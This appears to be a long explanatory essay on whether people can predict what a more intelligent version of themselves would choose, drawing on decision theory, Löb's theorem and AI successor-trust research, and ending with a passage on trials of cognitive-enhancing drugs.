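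Asking people to specify in advance how they would like to be improved doesn't solve the problem, because they may give conflicting answers or specify the improvements badly. Asking how they would want to be improved if they had already been improved is circular. Carlsmith concludes that people have to decide for themselves how much authority to give their imagined selves.

The routes may still lead to similar places, as Carlsmith accepts. He thinks few of his possible selves would devote themselves to producing helium or eating bricks, so there may be patterns even without a single answer. A forecaster could use those patterns. If 900 out of 1,000 plausible routes left a person still caring about the sick, that person could predict "I would still want to cure diseases" with about 90 per cent confidence. But nobody can follow 1,000 routes, and people may judge a route plausible partly because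 they like where it ends.

The view that a person's aims would depend on what they learn and experience along the way seems the most realistic of these for large changes that take years, since this already happens on a small scale in ordinary life. The view that their aims would persist is more plausible for the first days after a gain, when the enhanced self would have the same memories, family and half-finished plans. Someone predicting their aims should therefore say what point in time they are predicting for, and roughly what they expect to read, do and live through before then.

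### Leaving the forecast to a more capable reasoner

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way to choose the goals of a very capable machine. Its premise is that people can't predict well how they would act if they were far more intelligent. Instead of asking people for a list of wishes, the machine would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

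A comment under crazy88's essay describes the basic method. The machine watches how a person makes decisions and builds a model that predicts them. If the person is about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it is water, an accurate model predicts that they will drink it. The machine then tries to separate what the person wants from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its own better ones and runs the model again. The second run shows that the person wants water, so the machine doesn't hand them the bleach.

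Crazy88 and a co-author point out that Yudkowsky's proposal is less demanding than Railton's definition. Railton has to say what a person's good is in every possible case, while Yudkowsky's machine only has to estimate people's aims well enough to be useful, so it can tolerate some vagueness that would be a problem in a definition. In theory, the proposal also avoids the problem posed by Vinge's principle if the machine reasons at least as well as the improved people whose wants it predicts.

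Greater ability would not remove the other difficulties. The method assumes that a person's wants can be separated from their beliefs, and according to the comment itself, an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy. If people's aims depend on the route, somebody also has to choose which routes the machine follows. Yudkowsky's definition partly addresses this by relying on the extrapolation only where it "converges rather than diverges". Where different routes lead the same person to different aims, a perfect forecaster would have several answers.

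## Being told what one is going to do

A forecaster who could follow all of those routes might find that most of them led to the same act, and could then tell the person what it was. Suppose Ruth, a hospital accountant, learns in this way that she would leave her job within a year if she were far more intelligent. She might resign tomorrow, before becoming any more intelligent. She might feel that she has nothing left to decide. Or she might resent the forecast and stay. Philosophers and economists have built arguments on each of these reactions, and some of those arguments seem to show that nobody can know how they will act.

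### Discovering something before one discovers it

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks theories that claim to foretell the course of history. In outline, he argues as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

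Popper supports the second premise by saying that, if knowledge grows at all, we cannot anticipate today what we will only learn tomorrow. Anyone who worked out tomorrow's discovery today would have made it today.

The same reasoning applies to a single life. Suppose Ruth's enhanced self would leave because it had found a better way to schedule operations and wanted to introduce it at other hospitals. To predict this by her own reasoning, Ruth would have to find the better schedule herself. She would then know what her enhanced self knows about scheduling, and in that respect she would have become her enhanced self.

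She would have become only slightly more like her more intelligent self, though, because she would have reached only one of its conclusions. A schoolchild who follows Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes has one of Euclid's thoughts but not his ability to find others.

Popper's argument also allows many predictions. It rules out knowing in advance what a discovery will be, but people can still know that one will come. A patient waiting for a test result knows that she will learn by tomorrow whether she is ill, and she may know that the odds are nine to one in her favour. The argument applies only to people predicting their own discoveries. A teacher can predict quite accurately what a pupil will understand next week, so someone more capable than Ruth's enhanced self might predict its conclusions without difficulty.

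Many acts do not depend on discoveries. Popper accepted that economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions. Similarly, if most very able hospital accountants left for better-paid work, that would be a reason to expect Ruth to leave.

The physicist Seth Lloyd makes a related claim about decisions, which Ismael (2019) describes and criticises in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. Lloyd treats a person as a computer trying to predict its own next decision. He argues that there is no general way to tell whether it will reach a decision at all. He also argues that in general it can't find out what the decision will be without doing something at least as complex as deliberating, so the only sure method is to deliberate. Ismael replies that a shortcut would not help, because the person could take the prediction into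 account and decide differently.

Even without a shortcut, predicting one's own decision can turn into making it. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, writes that a close friend may predict what someone will do by thinking about the facts that person will find convincing. If Ruth tried to predict her own decision this way, she would be weighing her reasons for leaving, and if they convinced her, she would probably decide to leave. This doesn't happen when she gets the forecast from somebody else, because she then learns the outcome without the reasons for it.

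### Copying one's enhanced self

Once Ruth knows what her enhanced self would do, she can often do it herself. She doesn't need greater intelligence to write out each step of a calculation, ask a colleague who knows more, or write a short resignation letter.

This gives people a way to examine their own claims. Anyone who says "If I were smarter, I would leave my job" can ask why they are not leaving today. They may not yet be smart enough for the work they would leave to do, or they may be worried about the rent or what their parents would think.

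Copying an act goes wrong when it is the first step in a plan that the copier lacks the ability to finish. A club player who learns that Deep Blue would sacrifice a rook can make the same move, but she loses the rook for nothing if she cannot find the moves that should follow.

White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* analyses plans in which starting and then failing to finish is worse than never starting. His example is calling one's mother on Mother's Day. Calling and being kind would be best, but someone who expects to say something cruel once she answers should probably not call. White is concerned with flaws of character, but a lack of ability creates the same problem.

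Suppose that leaving to do research and succeeding would be worth 10 to Ruth, leaving and failing would be worth 2, and keeping her job would be worth 6. Leaving is the better choice only if her chance of success is above one half. With a 90 per cent chance, her enhanced self can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so it leaves. With a 20 per cent chance, Ruth can expect 3.6, so she should stay. The forecast about her enhanced self was correct, and copying it would still be a mistake. (Railton's adviser would not make it.)

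Users of one online forum discussed an exercise in which people facing a problem ask themselves, "What would you do if you were smarter?" One user remembered hearing that it had worked for others, although it sounded as if it shouldn't. He suspected that people were answering the easier question of what they would do if they were not stuck. Another suggested that most people do not apply their full ability to most problems, so with deliberate effort they can sometimes do as well as a smarter person does by habit.

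If that is right, the exercise should help less with people who are already working as hard as they can. One user predicted this for professional chess players and graduate students in mathematics. The user thought the exercise might also fail for people who had seen few examples of useful intelligence and so had nothing to imitate.

The evidence is only a recollection of other people's reports, but the idea would be easy to test. Researchers could give the same puzzles to people who imagine being smarter, people who imagine not being stuck and people who are paid for each correct answer. If all three groups improved by the same amount, imagining being smarter would only be drawing out ability people already had. Someone who usually solves six puzzles out of ten, and solves eight after imagining being smarter, has learned what they can do when they try, but not how a smarter version of themselves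 would approach the other two.

### Deciding and predicting at the same time

The philosopher Isaac Levi raised a different worry with his slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In its weak form, the thesis is that while Ruth is deciding whether to leave, she cannot rule out either leaving or staying, because if she were certain that she would leave, she could no longer choose to stay. In its strong form, the thesis is that while she is deciding, she should not assign any probability to leaving, not even 60 per cent.

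Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the strong form by imagining a bet. Suppose that Ruth prefers leaving, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £100 if she leaves. She should be willing to pay £99 for it, because she can buy it, leave and be £1 better off. The same is true of any price below £100. If the most she would pay measures her confidence, she must be certain that she will leave. By the weak thesis, leaving is then her only option. A theory of rational choice would be no use to her, since it could never rule out an option that she had. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should assign a probability to leaving while she deliberates.

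Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that Ruth's willingness to buy the ticket and leave does not mean that she is willing to buy it whatever she then does. If she has any doubt about whether she will leave, £99 is too much to pay. Similarly, a driver behind a slow lorry may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he is unsure that he will change lanes. Offering the ticket also gives Ruth a new reason to leave, so it may change the probability it is supposed to measure. Rabinowicz concludes that bets are a bad way to measure such probabilities, but that this is no reason to think people don't have them.

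Levi answers that if leaving is really one of Ruth's options, she controls whether she leaves, so there is no room for the doubt. If she does have the doubt, he says, she is predicting rather than deliberating. He accepts that people can coherently assign probabilities to their own choices, but thinks these probabilities are useless in making the choices.

Rabinowicz suggests two uses for probabilities of one's own choices. Someone who is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option can save time by not thinking about it much. Such probabilities can also explain why people waver. In a well-known example, a man believes that Death has predicted whether he will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. As he becomes more inclined to go to Damascus, he thinks Death is more likely to be there, so Aleppo looks safer. When he turns towards Aleppo, Damascus looks safer again.

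Rabinowicz seems to have the stronger case, since people often have a fair idea of what they will choose before they finish choosing. Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rejecting many of the main arguments for Levi's thesis. According to Vavova, Hájek thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream views in decision theory and the theory of knowledge.

Even if Levi is right, his argument applies only to the choice a person is making now. White gives the example of someone lying in bed who thinks, "I will probably stay here, so I had better get up." If the thought persuades them to get up, the prediction is no longer true. But they can still predict today that they will oversleep on Friday, and set an alarm to prevent it. Similarly, Levi's argument doesn't rule out Ruth's predicting what she would do if she were far more intelligent, because she is not yet making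 that choice and may never have to.

### Knowing everything, including one's own choice

Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, explain what a person has reason to do in terms of what a perfectly rational and all-knowing version of them would do or advise. Derek Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that no such version could exist. His argument begins with these premises.

1. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
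2. Any perfectly rational agent can deliberate about at least one possible act.
3. An all-knowing agent knows, for every possible act, whether she will do it.

It follows that no agent can be both perfectly rational and all-knowing.

Baker then narrows the first premise, because deliberation is often how people know what they will do. If Ruth has thought about it and decided to mow the lawn, she knows that she will mow it, and this knowledge doesn't conflict with her having deliberated. The conflict arises when the knowledge comes from another source, such as a brain scan, an oracle or her own past record.

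Even knowledge of that kind can leave room for deliberation. Someone may know from long experience that they never finish a paper without a deadline, and still sensibly consider whether to finish this one, in case it is the first exception. Baker's final version of the premise is therefore that an agent who is certain she will do something, on grounds other than her own deliberation, cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it. An all-knowing agent would be certain of everything and would always have such grounds, so the conclusion still follows.

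He also tries to show why the premise is true. Suppose Ruth is certain that she will leave and that she will leave only if she decides to. She cannot rationally revise a certainty, and she cannot coherently decide to stay while she holds both beliefs. Staying is therefore not in her power, and if she is rational she must think about her departure as a fatalist would.

An obvious objection to the second premise is that an agent who never makes mistakes doesn't need to deliberate. Baker answers that being rational includes being able to deliberate, and that theories like Smith's need deliberation because they explain people's reasons by imagining it done perfectly. Another suggestion is that the agent could ignore what she knows about her choice while she makes it, as a teacher ignores his students' taste in music when he marks their essays. But it makes sense to ignore information only if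 it is irrelevant or misleading. In Baker's view, these theories give no way to identify such information, because they use the agent's choice to define what is relevant.

The argument has little force against an enhanced self that is merely far more intelligent. A person with a score of 180 would still not know everything about their own brain, and a 95 per cent chance of leaving is not a certainty. Baker himself describes an agent who is extremely knowledgeable but "just ignorant enough to make room for deliberation". He suspects that being certain of a 70 per cent chance would also rule out deliberation, but Ruth could know that 70 per cent of similar people leave without being certain that her own chance is 70 per cent. He also leaves open whether the argument affects Railton's account of what is good for a person.

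Hieronymi doubts that even certainty rules out a decision. In her view, people have nothing to decide when the outcome does not depend on their decision, however sure they are of it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness that no choice of theirs can affect, so they have nothing to decide even though the outcome is uncertain. Someone else may be certain that they will marry their partner and still have to decide to, because the wedding will not happen otherwise.

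In one of her examples, a woman pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning, before 7:30, she decides to stay on the sofa. She remains confident that the scientists will change her mind, and at 7:30 she thinks she may as well go. She could make the decision while still believing the prediction that she would make it.

This casts doubt on Baker's premise. His proof shows that a woman who is certain she will leave cannot coherently decide to stay, but it doesn't show that she cannot decide to leave, and she will not leave until she decides to. Baker could ask why she would weigh her reasons when she already knows what she will decide. She might still weigh them because that is how she will come to leave, or because she wants to know why she is leaving.

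Another of Hieronymi's cases is closer to Ruth's. A friend confidently predicts that a person will adopt a child, and the person trusts the prediction, although they don't yet see the reasons the way the friend expects them to. As they come to see the reasons that way, they become more convinced that the friend was right. Ruth could treat a forecast about her enhanced self in the same way, if she had reason to trust the forecaster.

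Hieronymi calls these happy cases, because people would want themselves to do what they predict. Forecasts can also be unwelcome. If Ruth learned that her enhanced self would lose interest in her children, she might plan around that, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. She could refuse the enhancement, or put her savings in a trust that only the children could use. Her precautions might prevent what she had been told would happen.

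### A box that does the opposite

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that nobody could always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and her situation, and even if she leaves nothing to chance. Ismael describes a box that a forecaster couldn't always predict either, though it isn't free in any interesting sense. The box has a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if they feed it the prediction that it will flash red, it flashes green.

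Anyone who can write a simple computer program could build such a box, and nothing in it happens by chance. Yet a forecaster who has to reveal the prediction to the box will always be wrong, however much they know and however fast they can calculate. The prediction helps cause the flash, so the forecaster must predict their own prediction, then revise it accordingly, and so on without end. A bystander who sees which prediction goes in can predict the flash correctly.

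People can choose to behave like the box, or they can do the reverse and follow whatever forecast they hear. The table shows what would happen if Ruth heard a definite forecast.

| Ruth's attitude to forecasts | Told that she will leave | Told that she will stay | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | Stays | Leaves | Neither |
| Conformist | Leaves | Stays | Both |
| Indifferent, and wants to leave | Leaves | Leaves | That she will leave |

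The contrarian will falsify any forecast she is told. The conformist will do whatever she is told she will do, so a correct forecast shows no insight into her, since the opposite forecast would also have come true. Ismael compares a person's decisions to forecasts that make themselves true. If someone asks a machine which answer it is about to display, its reply will be correct whatever it displays. Likewise, when someone who can leave says "I will leave", this may be more a decision than a forecast.

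Ismael notes that announcing a forecast hardly affects who wins an Oscar, but that published forecasts influence who votes and how people trade shares. The effect is probably smaller when the forecast is something the person wants. A driver who hears that she will reach the airport has no reason to miss her turning, unless she dislikes being predictable more than she wants to arrive. Predictions of outcomes a person wants should therefore be more likely to stay true after she hears them than predictions of her acts.

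### An announced forecast that comes true

The contrarian defeats the forecaster because she can only leave or stay, and the forecaster must name one. A forecaster allowed to give a probability can do better. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, provided their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Herbert Simon reached a similar result for election forecasts that year.

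Suppose that Ruth is mildly contrary. If she hears that her chance of leaving is p, her actual chance becomes 0.8 − 0.5p. A forecaster who announces 0.8 will be wrong, because she will then leave with a chance of only 0.4. Announcing 0.4 doesn't work either, since it raises her chance to 0.6. The correct forecast must equal the chance that it produces:

p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.8, and p ≈ 0.533

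If the forecaster announces 0.533, her chance becomes 0.8 − 0.267, which is again 0.533.

With one person and one act, at least one forecast must remain correct after it is announced if the person's reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the chance of the act jump. The actual chance cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast in that range. The result can fail if the reaction jumps. For example, if Ruth's chance of leaving is 0.9 when the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise, no announced forecast is correct.

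A correct forecast can exist and still be hard to reach. With the first formula, a forecaster who starts at 0.8 and keeps correcting the figure will announce 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, getting closer to 0.533. If Ruth's chance were 1 − p, the correct forecast would be 0.5, but the same forecaster would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

The forecaster also has to know how Ruth reacts to the forecast. If her chance of leaving is actually 0.8 − 0.3p, announcing 0.533 makes it 0.64, about 11 percentage points higher than forecast. A correct forecast close to one half is little help in predicting what any one person will do, but it is more useful for a group. If 1,000 people reacted as Ruth does in the first case and each heard the figure 0.533, about 533 of them would leave.

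### Sealed and coarse forecasts

The difficulty comes from announcing the forecast, so a forecast kept in a sealed envelope until after the act avoids it. Aaronson (2013) makes this point about one person predicting another in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. A sealed forecast can still be wrong, and Aaronson regards it as an unsolved scientific question how well any outside observer could predict a human brain.

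Suppose Ruth has a 0.7 chance of leaving if she hears no forecast. The correct sealed forecast is then 0.7, and the correct announced forecast is still 0.533. These describe different situations, so a forecaster has to say whether Ruth will hear the forecast.

People cannot hide a forecast from themselves in this way. If Ruth predicts that she would leave, she will probably remember the prediction after she becomes more intelligent, especially if her memory has improved. She may then leave to keep her word, or stay because she is embarrassed by what she used to think. A friend could write the forecast and hide it, but an enhanced Ruth who knew the friend well might work out what it said. Ismael mentions a version of the puzzle, from the philosopher Michael Scriven, in which the contrarian never hears the prediction but has the same information as the forecaster and works it out.

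A less precise forecast is more likely to stay correct after the person hears it. With the first formula, Ruth's chance of leaving is between 0.3 and 0.8 whichever probability she hears, so that range is always correct. Even a determined contrarian cannot easily defy the forecast that she will keep living somewhere on Earth. But such forecasts leave out most of what people want to know.

Popper's argument shows only that Ruth cannot reason her way to the content of a discovery before she makes it. Baker's shows, if his premise about certainty holds, that an all-knowing agent could not deliberate, but Ruth would not be all-knowing at any score she might reach. The man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo does not reach a stable answer, and neither does anyone whose attempts to correct a forecast keep overshooting. The contrarian only forces the forecaster to keep quiet or to say something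 vaguer.

If researchers could ever raise people's intelligence and compare what they did with what they had predicted, they could also measure how much predicting had changed their behaviour. They would ask only a random half of the participants for predictions. If 60 per cent of that half left their jobs within a year and 45 per cent of the others did, predicting would have raised the rate by about 15 percentage points.

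## A reasoner approving a more capable successor

Suppose a clinic now offers Ruth the enhancement itself, but this time nobody can give her a forecast of what she would do afterwards. She has to accept or refuse based on what she knows about how her enhanced self would make decisions. Researchers have studied a mathematical version of this choice, in which a computer program considers writing a more capable program to replace it.

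### Approving acts without listing them

A parent agent can't vet a more capable successor by working out what it would do in every situation and checking each act, because by Vinge's principle, a parent that could do this would already be as capable as the successor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, therefore argue that the parent has to reason about the successor more abstractly, which they call Vingean reflection. In their example, engineers might verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war will think of strategies that nobody listed beforehand.

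The parent can instead try to prove something about all the successor's acts at once. As Arbital puts it, the successor's acts should appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every act". Mathematicians can prove that the product of any two odd numbers is odd without multiplying every pair, because (2m + 1)(2n + 1) = 2(2mn + m + n) + 1. Similarly, if the hospital's bank releases no payment without two signatures, Ruth knows that every payment next year will have two signatures, although she can't name any of those payments.

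A parent could likewise hope to prove that its successor will act only after showing that the act is good. Soares and Fallenstein study proofs because people already use formal logic where they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software. Reliability matters even more if each successor approves another, since small risks add up over many approvals.

### A program that controls a dam

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. It uses a formal system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The program opens a gate only if it finds a proof in T that opening it is safe, meaning that the town below will not flood.

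The program considers building a successor that uses the same system and the same rule but finds proofs a thousand times faster. The successor could release water in ways the program would never have time to prove safe. The program treats building the successor like any other act, so it must first prove that doing so is safe.

1. The successor opens a gate only if T proves that opening it is safe.
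2. If T proves that opening a gate is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. So every gate that the successor opens will be safe to open.

The parent can establish the first line by examining the successor's code. It can prove the second line for a gate only if it can already prove that opening that gate is safe. This limit applies even though the parent relies on T whenever it opens a gate itself. It blocks the wanted inference, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as "my own reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound as well".

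### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

P can be any statement that T can express. The sign ⊢ means "proves", and the arrow means "if … then". □P means "there is a proof of P in T", which T can express because its proofs can be coded as numbers. The formula therefore means that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself.

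Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then P."

1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that T can describe, so T also proves that T proves L.
2. T then proves both "If T proves L, then P" and "T proves L", so it proves P.
3. T can itself carry out the first two steps, so it proves "If T proves L, then T proves P."
4. Now assume that T also proves "If T proves P, then P." Combining this with the third step, T proves "If T proves L, then P."
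5. But that sentence is L. So T proves L and, by the second step, it proves P.

Let P be the statement "Opening gate 5 is safe", and suppose that opening gate 5 would flood the town. If the parent could prove the second line of its argument for gate 5, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove P. The parent would eventually find this proof and open the gate. If it could prove that line for every gate, it would have a proof that each gate is safe to open, whether or not it is.

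The second line may well be true. If T never proves anything false, every gate that T proves safe is safe. But the parent can't prove this from within T unless it can already prove that every gate is safe to open.

The parent could still check the successor's proofs one at a time, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If the successor submits a proof that opening gate 3 is safe, the parent can read each step and then open the gate. But the successor would then be only an adviser, and it couldn't act faster than the parent can read.

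Self-reference matters when a reasoner approves a successor that uses the same methods of proof, at least if the approval has to be a proof. This obstacle may seem remote to software engineers, because they often prove useful facts about particular programs even though no method can settle such questions for all programs.

### Why weaker successors run out

The parent could use a stronger system than its successor does. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can prove the second line for a successor that uses T, so it can approve that successor. The successor then faces the original problem when it wants to build its own successor.

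Adding more assumptions postpones the problem. T₂ can assume that everything T₁ proves is true, T₃ can assume the same of T₂, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor with T₉₉, which can approve one with T₉₈. After 100 approvals, the latest agent uses T and cannot approve another like itself. According to the essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in an earlier paper that an agent can trust only agents with strictly weaker reasoning systems, if trust means formally proving that their conclusions will be true. Each successor might be faster than its parent and find longer proofs, but it could prove fewer truths, even with unlimited time.

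Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their subject "tiling agents" because they wanted a design that could repeat from one successor to the next, like identical tiles on a floor. The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* explains that the strongest fixes lead to contradictions and weaker ones can lead to endless delay.

Suppose an agent has to sound an alarm once, on any day. On Monday it proves that its successor will make sure the alarm sounds, so it does something else. On Tuesday the successor proves the same about the next agent. Each agent trusts the next, and the alarm never sounds. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. People can do something similar when they put off a hard decision because they expect to be wiser next year.

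*Vingean Reflection* reports that two constructions avoid both the delay and Löb's obstacle. One, called parametric polymorphism, roughly replaces a definite number of remaining steps, such as 100, with an unspecified number. The successor has one step fewer than its parent, but because the number is unspecified, it can use rules of the same form. Fallenstein proposed the idea and, according to reviews published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, presented a version with Soares at a conference in 2014.

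The other construction, the consistency waterfall, is an endless descending sequence of systems, each of which can show that the next is free of contradictions. This is weaker than showing that everything the next system proves is true, but it is enough to trust a proof that something never happens. Suppose the successor proves that, in its model of the dam, the town never floods. If the town did flood on day 40 of the model, the successor's system could prove that too, by running the model up to day 40. The system would then contain a contradiction, which the original reasoner has ruled out.

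A consistent reasoner can prove that the alarm will sound on some unspecified day even if it never does, because no particular silent day contradicts that claim. A parent that trusts its successor only to be consistent therefore can't use such a proof to justify waiting.

*Vingean Reflection* says that researchers regard neither construction as the final answer but haven't explained very clearly what more they want. Both constructions show that a reasoner can approve a successor despite Löb's theorem, although the theorem rules out the simplest way of doing so.

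### Trusting one's future beliefs

People seldom ask for proof before they trust someone, and a machine might likewise need only high confidence in its successor. Soares and Fallenstein warn that many of the same obstacles also affect early systems that reason with probabilities. However, a later system avoids them when it reasons about its own future beliefs.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. It is uncertain mainly because it hasn't yet done enough thinking. For example, it may know how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π but not have done so.

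The reasoner's probabilities act as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 per cent means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can work out efficiently could make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited sum. If the reasoner kept overpricing a recognisable type of statement, a trader could keep selling it shares in those statements, so it must eventually correct the mistake.

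Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner learns to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, their result is:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here φ is a statement, P_now and P_later are the reasoner's probabilities today and on some later day, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the reasoner thinks today that a certain digit has a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. Given that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure of a 7, it puts the chance at 95 per cent or more, because it assumes that its later self will have found a good reason.

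The reasoner doesn't extend this trust to paradoxes. Take the claim "My later self will give this claim a probability below 50 per cent." If the later self gives it exactly 50 per cent, the claim is false, so the present reasoner is right to reject it rather than adopt the later self's probability. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by making the trust vary smoothly with the later probability instead of starting abruptly at an exact figure.

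A related result is that the reasoner's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose Ruth reasons this way and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her job is pointless. She expects that after a year of thought she will put the chance at either 90 or 10 per cent. If x is the chance she now gives to ending up at 90 per cent, then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.2, so x is 0.125.

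Someone who says "If I were smarter, I would see that my job is pointless" is predicting what their smarter self would conclude. If they are sure of the prediction and trust their smarter self's judgment, they should already think their job is pointless. If they don't, they doubt either the prediction or their smarter self's judgment.

The sign ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as the days pass, but the theorem doesn't limit its size on any given day. A reasoner that has run for a million days might therefore still distrust its future self for no good reason. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply, and they call the algorithm impractical.

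The later self is also the same algorithm after more time to think, so it is closer to a person who thinks faster than to one who thinks better. The result is about whether statements are true, and the algorithm makes no decisions, so the result cannot show that a reasoner should trust what its successor will want.

### Leaving the choice to a later self

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove some first results about decisions. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to alter the other. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he did not show that an agent that reasons this way would trust its successors.

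In their main result, an agent knows that its later self will choose by the same rule it uses now, picking whichever act it expects to be best, but doesn't know which act that will be. The agent could alter itself now to force its later self to take a particular act. Under certain assumptions, it never expects this to turn out better than leaving its later self free to choose.

1. Forcing a later act is worth exactly as much as taking the same act freely, because the world rewards what the agent does and not how it came to do it.
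2. No act that the agent could force is worth more than the best act available.
3. The agent expects its later self's free choice to be worth at least as much as the best act.
4. So the agent has nothing to gain by forcing an act.

Suppose Ruth values funding a laboratory at 8 and expects her enhanced self's choice to be worth 7. She might then want to sign a contract forcing her enhanced self to fund the laboratory. But if her enhanced self still had her aims and judged at least as well as she does, it could fund the laboratory without the contract unless it found something better, so she should expect its free choice to be worth at least 8.

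The third step requires more than this. If an act Ruth has not yet thought through would turn out to be worth 10, she must already expect her later self's choice to be worth at least 10. Demski and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Their theorem also allows each alteration to fix only one later act, and they describe their results as sketches.

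An informal, unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens if the agent underestimates its later self. If it values the later choice at 2 points less than the best act, forcing an act can look better by at most 2 points. The proof doesn't magnify the error. For the agent to trust its later self fully, the error would have to shrink to zero as it learned, across all the alterations it could make. The note doesn't show that this would happen.

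### What people can borrow

These results support the conclusion that a reasoner can have good grounds for trusting a more capable one without predicting any of its actions, provided it knows enough about the other's reasoning and goals. People already trust each other this way. The board that hired Ruth could not have listed the entries she would make in the accounts, but its members knew that she was qualified and followed the accounting rules, and that auditors would check her work. They also had references from her previous employers and could dismiss her. But nobody has references for an enhanced self, and Ruth could not dismiss hers if the change were permanent.

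*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* presents the obstacle as a problem for anyone reasoning about their own future behaviour. This seems too strong for people, who do not usually need a formal proof that they will act sensibly in the future. They trust themselves because they have mostly acted sensibly before, which is closer to how a logical inductor learns.

A loose version of the obstacle may still apply to people. Someone who decides in advance that whatever their enhanced self concludes is right has adopted a rule much like the one that would make the dam's program open every gate. Under that rule, Carlsmith's altruist would have to accept egoism, because he knows that the novel would lead him to it. He would not be contradicting himself, as the program would, but he would have given up any way of telling whether the change was a mistake.

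People differ from these imaginary agents most in what they know about themselves. The dam's program can read its successor's code and verify that the successor opens a gate only after proving that doing so is safe. Ruth has no such description of how she reasons now, let alone how she would reason after the enhancement. The programmer also gave both programs the same definition of "safe", but philosophers disagree about whether greater intelligence would change a person's aims. Ruth therefore lacks the first line of the proof as well as the second. Demski and colleagues hope that such theorems will one day help people judge when to trust machines, but say the theorems are still far from yielding much practical advice.

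Ruth can still use the same form of argument by predicting a check that her enhanced self would make, whatever it then decided. Suppose that for 20 years she has never taken a major step without first making sure that she could pay the rent for six months. "Whatever job I take, I will have checked the rent first" is probably a safer forecast than "I will leave to do research", because it is based on a long record and fits many different choices. It could still be wrong, since her enhanced self might conclude that three months' rent is enough or lose interest in keeping the flat.

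## Trials of drugs meant to improve thinking

If Ruth's clinic offered an enhancement that wore off by the evening, she could write down how she expected to behave, take it and check her prediction. The closest existing equivalents are the drugs that some healthy people take to help them study or work. Researchers can give the same person such a drug on one day and a placebo, an identical capsule with no active ingredient, on another, and compare how the person behaves in each state.

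Most of this research concerns three drugs. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. In the United States, they prescribe amphetamine for both conditions.

### How much the drugs help

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of how well people who were not short of sleep performed in the hours after a dose. Because the studies used different tests, the paper expressed every effect in standard deviations. Intelligence tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of 0.2 equals 3 points on that scale.

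| Task | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Amphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a habitual response | 0.27 | 0.27† | 0.21 |
| Updating what one is holding in mind | 0.28† | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Keeping track of locations | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Recalling earlier material | 0.09 | 0.43† | −0.10 |
| Switching between rules | −0.02 | 0.02 | (one study) |
| Ignoring distractions | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
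| Staying attentive for a long time | −0.13 | 0.42† | 1.08 |
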